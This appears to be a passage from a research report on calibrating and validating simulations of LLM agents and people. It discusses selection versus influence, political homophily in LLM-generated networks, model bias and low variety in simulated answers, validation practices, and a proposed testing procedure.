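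The best data for predicting agents' behaviour come from agents. De Marzo and colleagues predicted group outcomes from the response curves of single agents, and Flint and colleagues did so from single agents' choice probabilities. Logs of deployed agents are also suitable because they reflect the real prompts, tools and memories that laboratory tests leave out, but they rarely separate selection from influence. Human data become relevant again if people and agents use the same platform.

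### Several mechanisms can produce the same pattern

Suppose half the links in a population join agents who disagree. An agent replaces a disagreeing contact with an agreeing one with probability $s$. If the two stay in contact, one adopts the other's view with probability $c$. Treating each link separately, the share of links that end up joining agents who agree is

$$1-\tfrac{1}{2}(1-s)(1-c)$$

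The share is 80% if agents only change contacts ($s=0.6$, $c=0$), if they only change their views ($s=0$, $c=0.6$), or if they do each with a probability of about 0.37. A researcher who fits this model to the final network learns the value of $(1-s)(1-c)$ but not how much each process contributed.

The difference matters when someone intervenes. If the operator stops agents from changing contacts, the share of agreeing links falls to 50% under pure selection and to 68% in the mixed case, but doesn't change under pure influence. Records of the same pairs at two dates would help distinguish these cases, because they show how many disagreeing pairs broke their link and how many came to agree. Even then, a hidden trait could explain some of the changes.

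Adjusting a simulation until its totals match human data doesn't solve this problem. In the simulations by Piao and colleagues, the consistency check made the two camps roughly equal, which brought them closer to real-world data. It did this by making agents less likely to change their minds, but human camps may be balanced for other reasons, such as parties changing their positions to win votes. The closer match is therefore weak evidence that the agents polarize as people do.

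### Turning survey answers into model variables

Surveys record answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree" but don't measure the distance between them. Many opinion models need numbers, so the modeller has to choose the spacing, and that choice can decide the result. Suppose five people each give a different answer on a five-point scale, and a bounded-confidence model lets each person listen to anyone whose opinion is within 0.3 of their own. If the modeller spaces the answers evenly, at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, all five people end up agreeing. If the modeller instead assumes that "strongly" marks a bigger difference and places the answers at 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1, the two people at the ends never listen to anyone else, and the population ends up in three groups.

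The size and speed of opinion changes are also hard to match. In the debates run by Cau and colleagues, an agent that accepts an argument moves one step on a seven-point scale, so it must accept at least six arguments to go from one end to the other. A person might make that move after one conversation or never, and a round of debate has no fixed length in days. A researcher calibrating such a model would have to estimate both the size of a step and the time between steps.

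An LLM agent's recorded opinion may differ from the one it expresses to other agents. In Piao and colleagues' simulation, an agent recorded as neutral wrote that it strongly supported the Democratic party. A researcher comparing the simulation with a survey would use the recorded opinion, but the other agents would read the text. The recorded opinions could therefore match the survey even if the agents influenced one another with quite different views.

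### Too few records of ties and views

Separating selection from influence among people requires panel data that record the same people's contacts and views at several dates. Such data are scarce, and even a single record of both contacts and views can be hard to get. *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily* (Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues, 2024) compared the structure of simulated networks with that of eight real friendship networks from groups such as physicians, students and prisoners. The data on the real networks did not include personal characteristics, so the figures for political homophily had to come from other studies.

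The problem is worse for extremist groups, whose members have reason to hide their contacts and views. Investigators may also learn of a group only after it has acted. Suppose 2 of 100 like-minded groups turn violent, and investigators document both but only 2 of the other 98. Half the documented groups are then violent, and a model fitted to those records would greatly overestimate how often such groups turn violent.

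### Realistic networks with too much political sorting

Chang and colleagues asked language models to build friendship networks among 50 fictional Americans, described by gender, age, ethnicity, religion and party. The models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, are now well behind the best available. When a model listed all the friendships at once, the networks were unrealistic. They were much better when it took the role of one person at a time and picked that person's friends from a list. If the list also showed the friendships formed so far, the network came close to real ones in density, clustering and the number of people with many friends. It matched the real networks better than standard network models did, even when the researchers fitted those models to the real data.

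These structural results come mainly from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Chang and colleagues featured because it matched the real networks best out of six models. Choosing a model by how well it fits is a form of calibration, so the claim that the simulated networks are realistic still needs to be tested on networks that weren't used to choose the model. The simulated networks also varied less than the real ones, which is partly to be expected because every simulation used the same 50 people, while the real networks came from very different communities.

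The result on politics is more robust, because it held for all six models. Links between parties were 82% rarer than expected when the list showed only personal traits and 66% rarer when it also showed existing friendships. On Twitter, they were 47% rarer. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B produced no links between parties. Describing people's interests didn't help, because the model invented stereotypical ones. It gave an interest in "social justice" to 62.5% of Democrats and 0.2% of Republicans.

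The comparison with Twitter is not quite fair, because the models were given the party of everyone on the list, while people choose friends from those they happen to meet and may not know how they vote. But the excess is still a problem for anyone using such a network to study polarization, since the two sides would be too separate before any agent had spoken.

Newer tests suggest that no single correction would work, because the direction of the error seems to depend on the task. Politics still dominated in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's 2025 experiments, but in the 2026 comparison with human participants, LLMs were less drawn to like-minded peers than people were.

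### The pull towards the model's own views

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), Taubenfeld and colleagues had agents playing Republicans and Democrats debate divisive American issues. The agents generally moved towards the underlying model's biases, even when these conflicted with their assigned identities. The researchers also trained the model on answers to political questions to change its bias and study how this affected the agents' behaviour.

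In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2024) found that their agents tended to agree on the scientifically accurate position and split only when prompts gave them a confirmation bias. This makes such agents a poor tool for studying why some people reject a scientific consensus, because the experimenter has to write the resistance into the prompt.

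The same pull towards the truth could also produce results that look like social influence. Larooij and Törnberg describe another experiment by Chuang and colleagues, on the "wisdom of partisan crowds", in which people's estimates become more accurate after they see their own party's average estimate. LLM agents reproduced the effect, but they might have improved on a second attempt anyway because of this pull. The experiment therefore needs a control in which the agents answer again without seeing an average.

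A much newer test found almost no political lean in a model's predictions of survey answers. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys. The paper's revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September 2026, to predict each person's answers. On 92 questions related to ideology, predictions based only on demographics leaned liberal by 0.03 standard deviations, while predictions based on interviews and surveys leaned conservative by 0.01.

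However, these simulated people answered alone, whereas the agents in the 2024 debates shifted their positions as they talked. A bias too small to detect in one answer could still build up over many exchanges, as the preference for the letter M did in the naming game. Testing this would require repeating the debates with a current model.

### Too little variety and too much ideology

LLM agents also tend to converge on an "average persona", according to research cited in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) likewise lists a lack of behavioural diversity among the main concerns about such simulations. Park and colleagues measured this and several related distortions:

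| Measure | Simulated from demographics | Simulated from interviews and surveys | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Variation explained by a single dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to participants | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

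The simulated people's answers varied too little on each question and were too consistent across questions. They resembled typical liberals or conservatives more than the human participants did. Since shared ideology requires linked attitudes, simulated people can look ideological before they have interacted. A researcher therefore has to measure the links between attitudes before the interaction and check whether they grow stronger.

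The narrow spread of answers can also distort group outcomes. In the earlier example with opinions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, a threshold of 0.25 leaves three groups. If the starting opinions are all 30% closer to the middle, as they would be with the spread in the first column, everyone ends up agreeing.

The exaggerated effects in the last row would mislead anyone who used simulated people to plan a study of real ones. The number of participants needed falls with the square of the effect, so a researcher who expected an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required. In one of the five experiments, the participants showed no significant effect, but people simulated from demographics did. The experiments came from published studies, so the model's training data may have included the original findings. This risk arises whenever researchers validate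 a language model against known results, as Barrie and Törnberg argued about the naming game. The participants' survey answers are a safer test because Park and colleagues collected them for the study.

### Changes in wording and model version

A calibrated parameter may also become inaccurate when the prompt is reworded. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, both the conformity and the lean changed with the wording. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) recommends checking that results are robust before using them to support scientific claims.

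New model versions cause similar problems. Park and colleagues found that when both models worked from demographics, Claude Opus 5.5 produced a narrow spread, while GPT-4o, an older model, showed little of this narrowing. A more capable model is therefore not guaranteed to show more humanlike variety. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares how well Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 predict survey results. The newer version came closer to the real distribution of answers on new questions, but it predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly less often (80.9% of cases, down from 82.9%).

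A model meant to predict agents has to describe these differences too. In Chen and colleagues' election scenario, drift varied so much between backbone models that an operator who calibrated a prediction on one would have to measure the responses again before applying it to another.

### What researchers actually validate

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used interacting LLM agents to simulate human social behaviour. In 15, the only validation was subjective, such as asking people whether the agents seemed believable. Another seven relied mainly on such judgements. Some researchers asked a language model to assess the simulation, which is circular if that model represents human behaviour the same way the agents do. Most studies reported a single run. If agents split into two camps in that run, the true rate of splitting could plausibly be anything from 2.5% to 100%.

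Larooij and Törnberg propose that researchers should at least test the mechanism or outcome the simulation is meant to explain, compare it with human data or preregistered experiments, and report several runs. By that standard, matching the style of real posts is weak support for a simulation of how opinions spread.

Some familiar social patterns are also too easy to reproduce. Orlando and colleagues (2025) validated a simulation partly by showing that most agents had fewer friends than their friends did on average. This effect is mostly arithmetic, because in any network where the numbers of friends differ, people with many friends appear on more friend lists and raise the average. A simulation could pass this test even if its agents chose friends at random.

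Cost is one reason for the lack of repeated runs. Testing ten values of each of two parameters, ten times per combination, takes 1,000 runs. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that this would cost $5,000 with 100 agents on OpenAI's cheapest model at June 2025 prices. They estimate half a million dollars for a stronger model, but their own figure of $100 per run gives a total of $100,000.

They conclude that such simulations appear unable to contribute theoretical insights or empirical findings, because the simulations are too complex to explain a mechanism and too poorly validated to count as evidence. The criticism of past practice is convincing, although one person classified all the studies and the search ended in March 2025. But their conclusion is too broad when applied to simulations meant to predict how AI agents behave. De Marzo and colleagues made useful predictions from response curves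 even though the models behind the curves are black boxes.

### Agents built from interviews

The strongest response to the calibration problem is the work of Park and colleagues, who compared simulated people with the individuals they represent. Simulations given only demographics matched those individuals' answers to 60.4% of questions from the General Social Survey, and simulations given interviews and surveys matched 72.8%. The participants themselves gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time, so that figure is a better standard than 100%.

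The size of the achievement depends on the baseline. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, so demographics added about one point. Interviews and surveys together closed two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency. The first version of the study became known for its 85% figure, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this was relative to participants' consistency. On that scale, the combined simulation now scores 92%, and giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%.

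Calibration can work with less than two hours of conversation. Removing a random 80% of each interview lowered accuracy with interviews alone only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Training a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions also helped. The trained model reached 75.2% accuracy and removed a median of 69% of the distortions found with demographics alone, compared with 54% for the prompted model.

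The results were worse for actions. In games with real money, none of the prompted simulations predicted people's choices more accurately than guessing the average choice for everyone. Adding information about a person did not significantly change the average error, and the simulated choices remained too close to those that would maximise earnings. These errors are a concern for research on harmful groups, where actions matter most.

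Accurate predictions of individuals also don't guarantee an accurate population, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 60 of 100 people answer yes and 40 no. A simulation that predicts yes for everyone is right about 60 people but has no disagreement left to study. Another simulation could match the total of 60 yeses but assign 40 of them to people who said no, making it right about only 20 people.

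Park and colleagues' simulated people never meet, which is why Larooij and Törnberg left an earlier version of the study out of their review. The study shows that researchers can calibrate individual answers, but it doesn't test how people choose contacts or influence one another. Researchers could next put some of the participants into discussion groups, have their simulated counterparts hold the same discussions, and compare how the answers of each changed. Real participants changed about a fifth of their answers in two weeks without such discussions, so the comparison would need a control group that only answered the questions twice.

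The European work shows that a simple baseline can predict a population's answers nearly as well as simulating its members, though the gain from simulation is worthwhile. It measures error as the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted distribution to match the real one. On questions held out of training but taken from familiar surveys, the system's error was 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6% for simply using the national figure.

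### A workable procedure

A researcher can avoid many of these problems by fitting the model to individual responses and then testing it on group outcomes not used in the fitting. For the twelve agents from the start of the report, who must decide whether to publish a finding now or wait, she would first record the exact model version, prompts and settings. She would then show each agent different numbers of peers in favour of publishing, with and without naming the peers as the source, and record how often it agrees. In a separate test, she would let each agent choose between contacts with different views and reputations. These tests give separate estimates of influence and selection, which she couldn't get from the final network.

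She would next use the estimates to simulate the group and write down the predictions before running the real agents together. The predictions should cover more than the final split, for instance how often agents change contacts, whether views or contacts change first, and what happens when nobody can change contacts. If the predictions failed, she could revise the model, but she would need new runs to test the revision. Like Flint and colleagues, she can simulate many groups without calling the language model each time.

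To simulate people, a researcher could follow the same steps with panel data. She would fit the model to changes in individuals' views and contacts in some communities, then use it to predict group outcomes in others. Those outcomes should be recent or unpublished, because older ones may be in the language model's training data. Without panel data, which probably don't exist for an extremist group, she could still use the model to show what might happen under stated assumptions, but not to estimate how likely it is.

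A simulation should be compared with a simple baseline that suits the prediction. For the twelve agents, the baseline could be that everyone keeps their first answer, or that the initial majority wins. If the initial majority wins in 85% of runs, a simulation that picks the right winner in 86% adds very little to that baseline. For changes in people's views, the natural baseline is that everyone repeats their previous answer. That prediction was right about four times in five in Park and colleagues' retest.

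The predictions should also include the uncertainty in the fitted parameters, which can be large near a tipping point. On De Marzo and colleagues' curve, a population with a conformity of 2 can stay in the state opposed to its lean if the lean is below about 0.27. If the researcher measures the lean as 0.25, give or take 0.05, she can't tell which side of that boundary the population is on. She should run the simulation with many values from that range and report how often each outcome occurs. The real runs are uncertain too. If 14 of 20 groups split, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. She should also repeat the test with several prompt wordings, and again whenever the developer changes the model.
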